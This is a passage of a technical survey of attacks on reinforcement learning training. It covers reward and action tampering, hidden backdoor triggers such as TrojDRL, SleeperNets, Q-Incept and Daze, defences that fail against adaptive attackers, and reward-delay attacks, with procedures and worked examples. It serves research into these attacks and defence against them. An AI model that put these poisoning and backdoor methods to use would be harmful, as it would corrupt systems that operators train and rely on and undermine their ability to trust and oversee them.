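An episode lasts two steps, and the attacker wants the learner to stay at every step in both states. If an episode starts in state 1, staying twice earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and under the rule the attacker may not change either reward. If the learner switches at the first step, the attacker can report a reward of 0 for the switch, but no less. The learner is then in state 2, where "stay" is also the target action, so the attacker must leave the reward of 0.6 for staying unchanged. Switching and then staying therefore earns at least 0.6 however the attacker falsifies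 the rewards, and the learner will prefer it to staying twice.

To succeed, the attacker would have to report a reward below −0.1 for the switch, which a range check would catch. Alternatively, he could break the rule and raise the first 0.25 to 0.36, so that the target path appears to earn 0.61. He would then have to add 0.11 in every episode, or 1,100 over 10,000 episodes.

The rule is stricter than the argument about cost requires, though. If every episode starts in state 1, a learner that follows the target policy never reaches state 2. The attacker could report 0.4 there instead of 0.6, and would only have to do so after the learner departs from the target policy. Switching would then earn 0 + 0.4, which is less than 0.5, and the total cost would stay low. This attack fails if some episodes start in state 2, because the learner then regularly collects the 0.6 while following the target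 policy. So the impossibility is most convincing for tasks in which normal behaviour passes through all the relevant states.

In other tasks, false rewards within the range are enough. Liu and Lai (2023), in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave a sufficient condition for this. They studied several learners that share one environment, but the condition also makes sense for a single learner. A learner that departs from the target policy can gain at most the difference between the highest and lowest average reward at each remaining step. The attacker can punish the departure by at most the target action's reward, since he cannot report a reward below 0. If the largest punishment exceeds the largest gain at every step, he can always make the departure look worse.

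Suppose an episode has ten steps and all average rewards lie between 0.90 and 0.95. A departure at the first step can gain at most 9 × 0.05 = 0.45 over the remaining nine steps, which is less than the 0.90 or more that the attacker can take away. With 100 steps, the possible gain rises to 4.95 and the condition fails. Long episodes and large differences between rewards therefore make it harder to attack the rewards alone.

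### What swapped actions cannot do alone

An attacker who can change only the actions fails in the same two-state task. When the learner tries to switch in state 1 at the first step, the attacker can let the switch through, and the learner earns 1 + 0.6 = 1.6. If he executes "stay" instead, the learner earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, exactly as much as on the target path. This tie is the best he can achieve, but the target policy has to be strictly better, because a learner with two equally good actions may keep choosing either.

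The attacker fails because "stay" is already the worst action in state 1, so he has nothing worse to replace a switch with. Liu and Lai (2021) therefore assume that in every state, at every step, at least one action is worse than the target action when the learner follows the target policy afterwards. An attacker who knows the task can then replace every departure from the target policy with the worst action, so the learner rates every alternative as worse than the target action. Action tampering alone can thus enforce a mediocre policy, but it can't enforce the worst possible one unless the attacker accepts the high cost of the exchange.

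An attacker who doesn't know the task has to find the bad actions by experiment. In Liu and Lai's method, LCB-H, the attacker usually replaces the agent's action with the target action when the agent departs from the target policy. With probability 1/H, where H is the number of steps in an episode, he instead executes the action with the lowest pessimistic estimate of its value. Rarely tried actions get very low estimates, so he tries them all before settling on one. Executing the target action often gives him the data to estimate what the target policy would earn after a bad action.

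Liu and Lai simulated the method on a task with ten states, five actions and a billion episodes of ten steps each. They attacked three learning algorithms with proven guarantees, and the number of swapped actions grew only logarithmically with the number of steps.

### The combined attack

With control over both actions and rewards, the attacker no longer needs a worse action to substitute. At each step, he does the following:

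1. He reads the state and the learner's chosen action.
2. If the learner has chosen the target action, he passes on the action and later the reward without changes.
3. If it has chosen anything else, he sends the environment the target action instead.
4. When the environment returns the reward for that action, he reports 0 to the learner and passes on the next state unaltered.

In the two-state task, the learner in state 1 tries to switch, but the attacker executes "stay" instead and changes the environment's reward from 0.25 to 0. The learner is still in state 1 for the last step, where the most it can earn is 0.25, by staying. Trying to switch therefore earns it at most 0.25 in total, compared with 0.5 for the target path. The swapped action keeps the learner from reaching the 0.6 in state 2, but without the false reward the two totals would tie at 0.5.

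The proof that this works in general goes backwards from the last step. At the last step, the target action earns its true reward, which is positive on average, and every other action earns 0, so the target action is best. At any earlier step, assume that the target policy is best from the next step on. The environment executes the target action whatever the learner picks, so every choice leads to the same next states with the same probabilities. The choices differ only in their immediate reward, which is again higher on average for the target action.

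As a result, the target action has both the highest immediate reward and the highest total. Even a short-sighted learner would find it.

This argument requires the target action's average reward to be above 0 in every state. Rangi and colleagues assume this to avoid ties, but the assumption excludes many environments that give no reward until the goal is reached, and many language-model training runs that score only the finished answer. At an intermediate step of such a task, the target action and a departure from it both earn 0, so the learner has no reason to prefer either. An attacker restricted to non-negative rewards would need another method in these tasks.

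Where the attack works, the environment executes the target policy from the first episode, before the learner has learned anything. During training, the learner gradually comes to choose the same actions itself, so the behaviour continues after the attack ends.

A long run of zero rewards might attract attention. An attacker who knows the task can avoid this by reporting slightly less than the target action's average reward. In state 1, he could report 0.20 for a switch instead of 0. The learner then loses only 0.05 per switch instead of 0.25, so it may take much longer to stop switching, and the attacker has to intervene more often.

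### Why the cost grows like the square root of T

The amount of tampering the combined attack needs depends on how often the learner departs from the target policy. The learner's regret, the total reward it misses during training compared with the best fixed policy, limits this number. For a good algorithm in this setting, regret grows roughly in proportion to √T, with further factors for the length of the episodes. This guarantee holds for any task of this kind, including the falsified one, because the attacker's rule depends only on the step, the state and the action. The learner therefore faces an ordinary Markov decision process in which the target policy is best.

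Let m be the smallest average reward of any target action. Each departure then costs the learner at least m in the falsified task, which gives

number of departures × m ≤ regret

For each departure, the attacker swaps one action and changes the reward by at most 1. If each swap counts as 1, the total tampering is therefore at most twice the regret divided by m, and it grows like √T.

Suppose the regret over T = 10,000 episodes were exactly √T = 100, ignoring all constants and logarithms. If every episode starts in state 1, a learner in the two-state task could then depart from the target policy at most 100/0.25 = 400 times, or in 2% of the 20,000 steps. Each departure adds 1 to the attack cost for the action and 0.25 on average for the reward, for a total of about 500. Exchanging the two actions at every step would bring the attack cost to about 20,000. Over a million episodes, the same calculation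 gives 4,000 departures, or 0.2% of the steps. The ignored factors can be large, so these figures illustrate how the attack cost grows but don't predict what a real attack would need.

The bound also means that a better learner can be attacked with less tampering. An efficient algorithm quickly stops trying actions that seem bad, and after that the attacker rarely needs to interfere.

Rangi and colleagues also show that √T is the lowest possible order of total tampering for an attack that must work against every good learner, since one known corruption-tolerant algorithm withstands any smaller total. Attacks on particular learners can require less. In the 2021 paper, Liu and Lai proved that the total tampering in their action-only attack is logarithmic against UCB-H, a version of Q-learning that gives rarely tried actions a bonus.

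These attackers all know which policy they want. An attacker who has a goal but doesn't know how to reach it can use the learner's environment to find out. In the 2023 paper, Liu and Lai let him choose every action for the first part of training and report a reward of 1 at each step, so the learner gets no useful information. He then enforces the best policy he has found. If this search takes T^(2/3) of the T episodes, or about 464 out of 10,000, the total amount of tampering also grows like T^(2/3), which is faster than √T but slower than T.

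### Rewards without a fixed range

If the learner accepts rewards of any size, the attacker doesn't need to change the actions. In the two-state task, he could report a reward of −0.15 for switching in state 1 at the first step. Even with the 0.6 that follows, switching would earn only 0.45.

To choose −0.15, he has to know that the switch leads to state 2 and what the learner can earn there. Rangi and colleagues give a method for an attacker who doesn't know this. He estimates the average rewards from the traffic and assumes the worst about the future: that the target path leads to the lowest average reward at every remaining step, and the departure to the highest. With exact estimates and a margin of 0.05, he would report

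0.25 + 0.25 − 1 − 0.05 = −0.55

This value is lower than necessary, but it works wherever the switched action leads. Early in training the attacker's estimates are uncertain, so he has to report still lower values. The total amount of tampering again grows like √T, with an extra factor for episode length. Because the attacker doesn't have to learn where each action leads, he avoids the separate exploration phase in the attack by Rakhsha and colleagues.

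So a range check on rewards can force the attacker to control the actions as well, but only if the range is tight. If genuine rewards lie between 0 and 1 but the learner accepts anything above −1, the reward of −0.55 passes.

### Actions on a continuous scale

A steering angle or a motor force can take infinitely many values, so an attacker can't try each one. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, studied an attacker who sees states, actions and rewards but can change only the actions, and who knows neither the task nor the learning algorithm. Because a learner will hardly ever reproduce a continuous action exactly, the attacker accepts any action within a fixed distance of the target.

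When the learner's action falls outside that distance, the attacker replaces it with the worst action he has found so far. His method, LCBT, searches for bad actions with a tree. The root is the whole range of actions, and each branching splits a range in two. For each range, he keeps a pessimistic estimate of what an action from it would earn if the learner followed the target policy afterwards. He follows the branches with the lowest estimates, executes the action he finds at the end, and updates the estimates after the episode. He splits a range once he has tried it often enough that its width is the main source of uncertainty, so the tree becomes finest around the worst actions.

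Luo and colleagues tested this on three small tasks with episodes of ten steps:

- A slider moves along a rod and earns more for longer moves, but falling off ends the episode with a penalty. The attacker wants it to stay on the middle 70% of the rod.
- A vehicle on a square plane earns more the closer it is to the centre. The attacker wants it to stay outside a circle around the centre.
- In a five-dimensional version of the vehicle task, the attacker wants the learner to keep the same distance from the centre.

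The learners used DDPG, PPO and TD3, three standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms. After training, Luo and colleagues measured how often the learned policy chose an action within the accepted distance of the target action in states that the target policy visits. For comparison, they ran an attack with full knowledge of the worst actions. The table gives the results after 400,000 training steps for the slider and 800,000 for the other tasks.

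| Task | Learner | Attacker knows the task | Attacker starts with no knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slider | DDPG | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Slider | PPO | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| Vehicle, two dimensions | DDPG | 77.5% | 70.7% |
| Vehicle, two dimensions | TD3 | 99.9% | 98.6% |
| Vehicle, five dimensions | DDPG | 88.1% | 64.6% |
| Vehicle, five dimensions | TD3 | 98.3% | 97.4% |

Chance doesn't explain these figures. A random action would fall within the accepted distance at most about 6% of the time for the slider, 8% for the vehicle on the plane and 0.5% in five dimensions. But the comparison doesn't include an unattacked learner, and in the vehicle tasks a normal policy would also head for the centre from far away, so some of the agreement may not be due to the attack.

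The choice of learning algorithm mattered more than the attacker's knowledge. TD3 came close to the target policy in both vehicle tasks, while DDPG never reached 90% in either. Attacking TD3 also required less tampering on the plane. Luo and colleagues attribute this to TD3's ability to cope with a changing environment, which the attacker creates by trying different replacements. In all three tasks, the number of replaced actions grew more slowly than the number of steps.

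The theoretical bound on the cost is of little use for training runs of this length. One of its terms is a logarithm times M × H³ × K^E, where K is the number of episodes, M is the number of cells the attacker divides the states into, and E is an exponent below 1. For the vehicle on the plane, M is 81, H is 10, K is 100,000 and E is 0.5. With all constants set to 1, the term comes to about 26 million before the logarithm, but the training lasted only a million steps. The evidence that the cost is low in practice therefore comes from the experiments.

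Dividing the states into cells also makes the attack hard to scale to larger tasks. With nine intervals per dimension, the plane needs 81 cells and the five-dimensional task needs 59,049. A robot with 17 sensor readings would need more than 10¹⁶. The attacker would then have to replace the table of cells with something like a neural network, and the proof would no longer apply.

### What the attacker has to see and the learner has to miss

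The attacker has to know the state to decide which action to execute, unless his target is the same action in every state, such as "always brake". Encrypting the observations would hide the state from him. He also has to catch most departures from the target policy. Suppose that in the two-state task he misses a fraction p of them. A switch at the first step in state 1 earns 0.25 when he intercepts it and 1.6 when he doesn't, for an average of 0.25 + 1.35p. This is less than the 0.5 earned on the target path only if p is below about 0.185, so an attacker who intercepts 80% of departures still fails.

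The attacker must also control the right links. A remote robot may receive its commands and return its readings over a single connection, in which case controlling that connection is enough. If a language model sends its tool calls to one server and receives its scores from another, he must control both connections. If the simulators run on the workers themselves, he cannot replace an action before it takes effect.

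The attack also relies on the learner having no independent record of which action the environment executed. If the environment reported that action in a form the attacker couldn't alter, for instance with a signature, the learner would credit the false 0 to "stay" instead of "switch", which would discourage the action the attacker wants to promote. The record would also show that "switch" had never been executed. An algorithm that favours untried actions would probably keep attempting it, so the attacker's need to tamper would not decrease over time.

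Even without such a report, someone who knows the system may be able to detect the swap from the observations. Under the combined attack, every action in a given state has the same effect on what happens next. In the two-state task, the learner tries to switch and stays where it was. In the slider task, each move should be exactly twice the commanded action, so a small step to the right that ends far to the left can't be genuine. A learner that starts with no knowledge of its environment has nothing to compare these results with, so it will treat them as facts about the task. Its operators usually know at least roughly what each command should do, but a valve that ignores commands looks much the same whether it is broken or an attacker has intercepted the commands.

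## Changing observations to plant a hidden trigger

The attacks described so far change how the learner acts in situations it meets regularly, so its operators can discover the damage by watching the finished policy. An attacker who can also alter observations can make the damage less conspicuous by training the learner to misbehave only when a particular pattern appears in its input. Security researchers call the pattern a trigger and the hidden behaviour a backdoor.

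In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) planted such backdoors in policies that play Atari games. They attacked A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), a policy-gradient method in which several workers play separate copies of a game and update shared neural networks without waiting for one another.

### What the attacker has to change

A3C trains two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates V(s), the total reward the policy will collect from state s onwards. The actor's updates depend on the advantage of each action:

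A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The update makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive, meaning that it did better than the policy's average choice in that state. So the attacker has to make one action look better than the others when the trigger is present, because attaching high rewards to the trigger isn't enough.

In the targeted version of the attack, he wants a specific action, such as "move left". He interferes at regular intervals during training:

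1. He stamps a grey square of 3 × 3 pixels in the top left corner of the game image before the policy sees it.
2. The policy chooses an action. A "strong" attacker replaces it, using the target action half of the time and some other action the other half. A "weak" attacker leaves it alone.
3. He reports a reward of +1 if the game executed the target action and −1 if it executed any other.

The −1 for other actions matters as much as the +1 for the target action. Suppose the agent takes the target action on half of the stamped observations, the true reward would be 0, and later rewards don't matter. If the attacker only adds the +1, the critic learns a value of 0.5 for these observations, and the target action has an advantage of 0.5. If the attacker also adds the −1, the value is 0 and the advantage is 1. On Breakout, the attack failed when the other actions kept their true rewards.

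In the untargeted version, the attacker only wants the policy to play badly. He replaces the action with a random one and rewards it with +1 whatever it is, so the policy learns to act almost at random when the trigger appears. Kiourti and colleagues list this attack for weak attackers too, but their procedure replaces the action, which a weak attacker can't do.

### Results on five games

In a later version of the paper, Kiourti and colleagues report results for five games. The targeted attack altered 20,000 of 80 million training observations, or 0.025%, and the policy then chose the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the trigger was present. The untargeted attack needed between 80,000 and 320,000 altered observations.

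To measure the harm, the researchers started at a random point in a game and showed the trigger continuously until the player lost a life. The table gives the average number of observations this took, followed by the points scored in that time.

| Game | Normal policy | Targeted, strong | Targeted, weak | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 822 / 250 | 24 / 1 | 27 / 1 | 32 / 2 |
| Q*bert | 570 / 7,890 | 34 / 70 | 35 / 658 | 68 / 965 |
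| Seaquest | 274 / 220 | 33 / 10 | 40 / 7 | 124 / 32 |
| Space Invaders | 221 / 161 | 75 / 2 | 140 / 13 | 102 / 50 |
| Crazy Climber | 664 / 13,870 | 423 / 0 | 483 / 0 | 446 / 0 |

In Crazy Climber, survival times vary too much for their differences to mean much, but the attacked policies scored zero. The weak attacker did nearly as much damage as the strong one in most games, so control over the executed action isn't essential here.

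On Breakout, the attack succeeded when the attacker spread 20,000 alterations evenly across training, and failed when they were all made at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. When the attacker altered a million observations, the policy failed to learn the game. The attacker therefore needs access throughout training, but should alter only about one observation in 4,000.

### Why the average reward looks normal

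Operators usually watch the average reward during training. With rewards between −1 and 1, a false reward differs from the true one by at most 2, so 20,000 false rewards directly change the average reward per step by at most 0.0005. By contrast, the false rewards used by Xu and colleagues could keep a simulated robot from learning to hop at all, which operators would notice.

The policy also still plays normally when the trigger is absent, because the trigger doesn't occur in ordinary observations and the network can learn a separate response to it. In the 2019 version of the paper, the attacked Breakout policies survived for 621 to 741 observations on average without the trigger, compared with 613 for the normal policy. The backdoored policy would therefore also pass a final test on clean observations.

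This isn't guaranteed for every task, though. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) describe a task with a fast and a slow path to the goal. If the trigger can appear at any step and the target action then earns a bonus, the slow path offers more chances to earn it, so the learner starts to favor that path even when no trigger is present. In their tests, a version of the weak TrojDRL attack left a car-racing policy with only about 27% of its normal return, a drop that an operator would have noticed.

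### Cancelling the future

SleeperNets, the attack that Rathbun and colleagues propose instead, also corrects a second weakness of fixed rewards, which can be too small to make the learner prefer the target action. Suppose that under the trigger the target action leads to a state with value 2, another action leads to a state with value 10, and γ = 0.9. TrojDRL gives a reward of 1 for the target action and −1 for the other, so their values are 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 and −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and the learner still prefers the other action.

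The SleeperNets attacker waits until an episode is over, stamps the trigger on some of the recorded observations and replaces each of their rewards with

bonus − γ × (value of the next state)

where the bonus is 1 for the target action and 0 otherwise. The false rewards in the example are 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 and 0 − 9 = −9. When the learner adds the discounted value of the next state, the future cancels out and the two actions are worth exactly 1 and 0. The attacker also adjusts the reward one step earlier, so that the trigger doesn't change the value of the normal state before it.

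Rathbun and colleagues prove that any policy that is optimal under this attack always takes the target action when the trigger is present, and is also optimal in the original task. The proof assumes that the trigger never occurs naturally and that the attacker knows the value of every state. In practice, the attacker waits for the episode to finish so that he can estimate these values from it. In six environments, including simulated driving and Bitcoin trading, the attack had a 100% success rate, and the policies kept at least 96.5% of their normal return. The success rate of the weak TrojDRL attack ranged from 57% to 99.8%.

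The experiments didn't include a defence. An obvious one would be to check for out-of-range rewards, since a reward of −9 stands out in a task whose true rewards lie between 0 and 1.

### Staying within the range of genuine rewards

*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) shows that a range check on rewards stops both earlier attacks in some tasks. Even TrojDRL's −1 fails the check on Q*bert, where genuine rewards are never negative. If the attacker in the example can report only rewards between 0 and 1, the target action is worth at most 2.8 and the other action at least 9.

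The paper's own attack, Q-Incept, avoids this limit by changing the recorded action. The attacker looks for a step where the learner chose a good action, such as the one that leads to the state worth 10. He adds the trigger to that observation, replaces the recorded action with the target action and reports a reward of 1. The learner then values the target action at 1 + 9 = 10. The attacker also adds the trigger to steps where some other action turned out badly. Because he edits the record afterwards, the environment never executes the false action.

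The theorem again covers both the attack's success and normal behaviour without the trigger, now with every reward inside the genuine range. It requires the attacker to know the best action in each state. In the practical attack, the attacker estimates this action with a Q-network trained on the learner's records.

When all attackers altered 0.3% of observations and kept rewards within the genuine range, Q-Incept achieved 100% success on Q*bert, Frogger and Pacman. SleeperNets reached 56%, 0% and 11%, and TrojDRL 23%, 4% and 14%. Q-Incept was weaker on a motorway-merging task, with 62% success even when it altered 10% of observations. Rathbun and colleagues think this is partly because that task has only positive rewards and ends at the first crash, so the attacker can't add penalties and the target action loses the agent a lot of reward.

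### Attackers with other kinds of access

More recent work studies attacks that need less access to the training data. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker wrote the simulator but can neither see nor change the rewards. In the paper's attack, Daze, the simulator occasionally adds the trigger to an observation. If the learner responds with the target action, the simulator shows it the same observation without the trigger and lets it choose again without penalty. If the learner responds with any other action, the simulator replaces its actions with random ones for a few steps.

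Random actions do badly in almost any task, so training on its true rewards leads the learner to obey the trigger. The attack is guaranteed to succeed and preserve normal behaviour in every task where acting at random is never optimal. On the simulated Hopper robot, with the trigger in 1% of observations, Daze succeeded 94% of the time and didn't reduce the policy's normal return. The backdoor also worked on real robots. A wheeled robot that normally avoids another vehicle at a crossing accelerated into it when the trigger was in view.

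In *Fox in the Henhouse*, by Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), the attacker has even less access and supplies only another player for the victim to train against. This player sometimes plays a sequence of moves that acts as the trigger, then loses on purpose if the victim responds as the attacker wants. With about 3% of the training data corrupted, the attack's success rate peaked above 90% and the victim's return fell by 80%.

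*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) presents two attacks on the software supply chain. TrojanentRL hides in the library that stores rollouts, so every policy trained with that library inherits the backdoor. InfrectroRL edits the weights of a finished policy and needs no training data. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) considers an attacker who can alter only some of a robot's sensor inputs. Its attack concentrates the triggers on moments when the decision matters most. An attacker who controlled only one of several separate sensor connections would face the same restriction.

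### Defences against triggers

Kiourti and colleagues tried defences designed for image classifiers. Activation clustering looks for training inputs that produce unusual activity inside the network, but the altered observations were too rare to form a group of their own. Neural Cleanse works on the trained network and searches for a small pattern that forces a particular output. It found something close to the trigger for the targeted attack on Breakout, but it failed on the untargeted attack because that trigger doesn't force any single output.

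Another defence, state sanitization, filters each observation to remove anything that doesn't resemble clean data. Against Q-Incept with an ordinary trigger, it cut the attack's success rate to 18%, and the policy still played well. Rathbun and colleagues then let the attacker run the same filter in advance and train the backdoor on whatever remained of the trigger. After that, no filter setting could stop the attack without ruining the policy's play. Daze adds another problem for the defender, because a malicious simulator can't supply clean data for comparison. Rathbun and colleagues recommend inspecting the simulator's code, though they admit this can miss things.

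Vyas and colleagues found that InfrectroRL evaded two leading defences in their tests. They also argue that retraining can't remove TrojanentRL if the defender uses the same infected library.

Several defences check the policy while it runs. *BehaviorGuard* (2026) looks for shifts in how often a policy chooses each action, and reports finding them for three types of TrojDRL backdoor. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) uses planning to detect and counter backdoors, and *PolicyGuard* (2026) checks individual steps. Given the experience with state sanitization, the most informative test of any of these defences would be against an attacker who knows how it works.

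### Whether a place on the link is enough

Kiourti and colleagues assume that the attacker changes only the observations, actions and rewards that pass between learner and environment. A man-in-the-middle attacker can do the same if the environment is remote and the link is unprotected. However, the experiments ran on a single machine, and the motivating scenarios were a dishonest cloud provider and a tampered simulator. The table shows where each attack could take place, based on what it has to change.

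| Attack | What the attacker changes | Where he could do it |
|---|---|---|
| TrojDRL, weak | live observations and rewards | link from a remote environment |
| TrojDRL, strong | the executed actions as well | links to and from a remote environment |
| SleeperNets | observations and rewards in finished records | link from worker to learner |
| Q-Incept | the recorded actions as well | link from worker to learner |
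| Daze | live observations and executed actions | the simulator, or possibly the links to a remote one |
| InfrectroRL | trained weights | a download, or the link that distributes weights |
| TrojanentRL | the library that stores rollouts | the training machine |
| *Fox in the Henhouse* | the moves of another player | inside the environment |

SleeperNets and Q-Incept also suit an attacker on the network. Both papers assume that the attacker has broken into the training machine, but the attacks edit batches of finished records, which many workers send to the learner. The attacker would have to keep each record consistent, because records often include the probability with which the policy chose each action. A learner that recalculated this probability from the altered observation could find a mismatch.

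A3C is a less convenient target. In its usual form, each worker runs its own game and sends network updates instead of records, so an attacker on that link would have no observations or rewards to alter and would need to take over a worker. Message authentication would stop attacks that require only access to a link, but not attacks from a malicious worker, simulator or opponent.

To use the backdoor, the attacker also has to put the trigger in the policy's observations after training. If the trigger is a physical object that he can place in front of a robot's camera, he no longer needs access to the connection. Securing the connection after training would not remove the backdoor.

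## Delaying and reordering genuine rewards

Sarkar, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Delay Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied an attacker who changes only when genuine rewards reach the learner. Most of the attacks described so far instead put something false into the training data, such as a number, an action or an image. Because the environment really produced each delayed reward's value, the rewards pass a range check. If they carry message authentication codes, those codes are valid too.

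Sarkar and colleagues consider an attacker who has taken over the scheduler, the program that decides the order in which a machine runs its tasks. A car that learns to follow a lane might compute its reward from camera and GPS data, and if the scheduler runs that computation late, the reward arrives late. They point to ROS 2, a common software framework for robots, which makes few security checks and lets anyone with access to the software replace the scheduling component.

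### How a late reward reaches the wrong action

Suppose the car's Q-values all start at 0, the step size α is 0.5, and the attacker delivers each reward one step late. The reward just before the first step was 0.

| Step | Position in lane | Action | True reward | Reward received | New Q-value, no attack | New Q-value, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | centre | straight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
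| 2 | left of centre | steer right | +1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | right of centre | steer right | −1 | +1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | right edge | steer left | +1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The Q-values of each next state are still 0, so the Bellman error equals the reward received, and the Q-value changes by half that reward. Steering right at step 3 is a mistake, but it receives the +1 from step 2, and the correction at step 4 receives the penalty for the mistake. The next time the car is right of centre, it will prefer to steer towards the edge, and once there it will avoid steering back.

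On a later pass, step 2 receives some of the credit from step 3, because its update includes the discounted value of the next state. But the mistake at step 3 keeps its undeserved 0.5 until other rewards correct it.

In a task that never ends, a constant delay of d steps doesn't change which policy is best, because it multiplies every policy's discounted total by γ^d. But the learner fails because the current state and action no longer determine the reward it receives. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026) handles late observations and actions by adding recent states and actions to the learner's input. This would also work for rewards with a known constant delay, but the number of possible inputs grows quickly with the delay. With four actions and a delay of eight steps, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 possible sequences of actions alone. An attacker who keeps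 varying the delay would also defeat this remedy.

### Free reordering and shifting

Sarkar and colleagues gave their attacker a store of recent rewards. In the less restricted attack, each new reward goes into the store, and the attacker chooses which stored reward to deliver for the current step. The attacker can swap or drop rewards but can't delay one by more than eight steps.

Secure time stamps stop the attacker from shuffling rewards if the learner rejects any reward stamped earlier than the previous one. The attacker can still carry out what the paper calls a reward shifting attack, in which he holds rewards back until the store is full, drops some of the oldest, and releases the rest in their original order.

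If the learner assigns these rewards in order to the steps that still lack one, each reward goes to an earlier step than its own. In the table, dropping the 0 from step 1 would give +1 to step 1, −1 to step 2 and +1 to step 3. The time stamps would still be in order (2, 3, 4), but the learner would again reward the mistake at step 3 and would now penalise the good decision at step 2. To detect this, the learner needs an identifier that ties each reward to its step.

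### How the attacker learns what to deliver

Choosing the attacker's rewards is itself a reinforcement learning problem, as it was for Zhang and colleagues, so Sarkar and colleagues trained a second program to do it. The learner and the attacker each use a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates Q-values. The attacker's network takes as input the latest transition, the stored rewards and the learner's current Q-function, and chooses which stored reward to deliver.

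The attacker wants the finished policy to score badly, but he finds out whether it does only after training, which is too late to guide each choice. Sarkar and colleagues gave him a stand-in reward that he can calculate at every step:

1. He works out what the learner's Q-values for the current state would become after an update with the reward he has delivered.
2. He converts these new Q-values into probabilities, with higher values getting higher probabilities.
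3. He uses the probabilities to average the learner's *old* Q-values. The stand-in reward is the negative of this average.

For example, suppose the learner values "left" at 2 and "right" at 1. If a delivered reward leaves these values unchanged, the learner chooses "left" with probability 73%, and the attacker's stand-in reward is −(0.73 × 2 + 0.27 × 1) = −1.73. If a different reward lowers the value of "left" to 0, that probability falls to 27%, and the attacker gets a higher stand-in reward of −(0.27 × 2 + 0.73 × 1) = −1.27. The attacker therefore gains by pushing the learner towards actions it has just rated poorly. Early in training, those ratings are almost arbitrary, so the stand-in reward is probably a poor guide to real harm.

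The calculation is also approximate because the attacker predicts the update from only the latest transitions, while a DQN trains on random samples of past transitions kept in memory. But this memory also helps the attacker, since a reward stored with the wrong action can affect many later updates.

### Ruining the policy on Pong and Breakout

The experiments used the Atari games Pong, which ends with a score between −21 and 21, and Breakout, in which the score rises from 0. Sarkar and colleagues tested the learner on separate games after each training episode.

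Under free reordering, the learner scored close to −21 on Pong and close to 0 on Breakout, so it had learned practically nothing. But the trained attacker did hardly better than two simple baselines, one that delivered a random reward from the store and one that delayed every reward by exactly eight steps. Someone who only wants to ruin the training therefore doesn't need a learned attack or any knowledge of the Q-function.

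Doubling the longest permitted delay to 16 steps made very little difference, but the scores were already near the minimum and could not have fallen much further.

A delay of eight steps matters a lot in Pong, even though the learner must already connect each point to a stroke made many steps earlier. This may be because the late reward arrives after the ball has left the screen. The picture then looks much the same whichever player scored, so +1 and −1 are credited to almost identical observations and largely cancel out. Sarkar and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

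The attack also works on a network that already plays well. When training continued with delayed rewards, the network's score fell roughly exponentially on both games, and the simple baselines did as much damage as the trained attacker. A system that keeps learning after deployment could lose a good policy if an attack began long after its initial training.

The time stamp check gave almost no protection. Under shifting, the learner scored about −20 on Pong, so the check raised the score by only about one point on a 42-point scale. On Breakout, the score stayed far below normal. Here the trained attacker did better than one that dropped rewards at random, and its advantage grew during training. Random shifting still seriously damaged an already trained network.

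An operator would notice scores like these. The cause would be harder to find, because training can fail for many reasons other than tampering and the logs would contain only genuine rewards.

### Teaching a chosen action

In the targeted attack, the attacker wants the learner to stand still in states where a well-trained network would move, and doesn't mind what it does elsewhere. The attack's success rate is the share of visits to these target states in which the learned policy stands still.

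For this purpose, Sarkar and colleagues changed the stand-in reward so that the attacker earns +1 if an update brings the learner's action probabilities closer to the target policy and −1 if it moves them further away. They also hand-wrote a simple rule under which, in a target state, the attacker delivers the highest stored reward if the learner currently prefers the target action and the lowest if it doesn't. In other states, the attacker delivers a random stored reward.

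Both methods had clearly higher success rates than the baselines on both games. The trained attack improved as training went on, while the baselines stayed at about chance or declined slightly. Allowing longer delays again made no difference. Targeted shifting also beat random shifting on both games, so an order check doesn't prevent targeted attacks either.

This goal is harder because the attacker can't invent a reward, so he can encourage an action only if a high reward is in the store at the right moment. In Pong, the reward is 0 except when a player scores, so for most steps every stored reward is 0 and his choice has no effect. His choice would matter more often in a task with frequent and varied rewards.

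Standing still is also a fairly easy target, because it is the same action in every target state and the attacker doesn't need to preserve good play anywhere else. The experiment therefore doesn't show that delay alone could plant a complicated policy or a hidden trigger.

### What an attacker on the link could do

The compromised scheduler in these experiments runs on the learner's own machine, so the attack comes from an endpoint. Sarkar and colleagues also assume that the attacker can read the learner's memory but not write to it. The attacker might read it with privileged access to the operating system or through a side channel, which leaks information indirectly, for instance through the processor's cache.

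An attacker on the link can delay messages but can't read the Q-function. The attacker might reconstruct a Q-table from the traffic, but not a DQN, because a DQN starts from random weights and trains on random samples.

Encryption and authentication don't prevent delay. Preuß Mattsson, Fornehed and colleagues (2022), in *Attacks on the Constrained Application Protocol (CoAP)*, an IETF draft on a protocol for small sensors and actuators, explain that an attacker on the path can hold back any packet for as long as he likes. Whether he can also reorder messages depends on how the network carries them:

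- TCP delivers data in order. With TLS encryption on top, no later message on the same connection can overtake a delayed one.
- UDP sends packets independently. Its encrypted counterpart, DTLS, accepts a late packet if it falls within a replay window, which by default covers 64 packets. A reward that arrives eight messages late is well inside it. The window only stops the receiver from accepting the same message twice.

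| Ability | Compromised scheduler | Link with authentication only | Link with authentication and encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay a reward | yes | yes | yes |
| Reorder rewards | yes | over UDP, within the window | over UDP, within the window |
| Choose rewards by value | yes | yes | no, unless message lengths or timing reveal the value |
| Read the Q-function | yes | no | no |

The table leaves out unprotected links because an attacker there could simply change the rewards.

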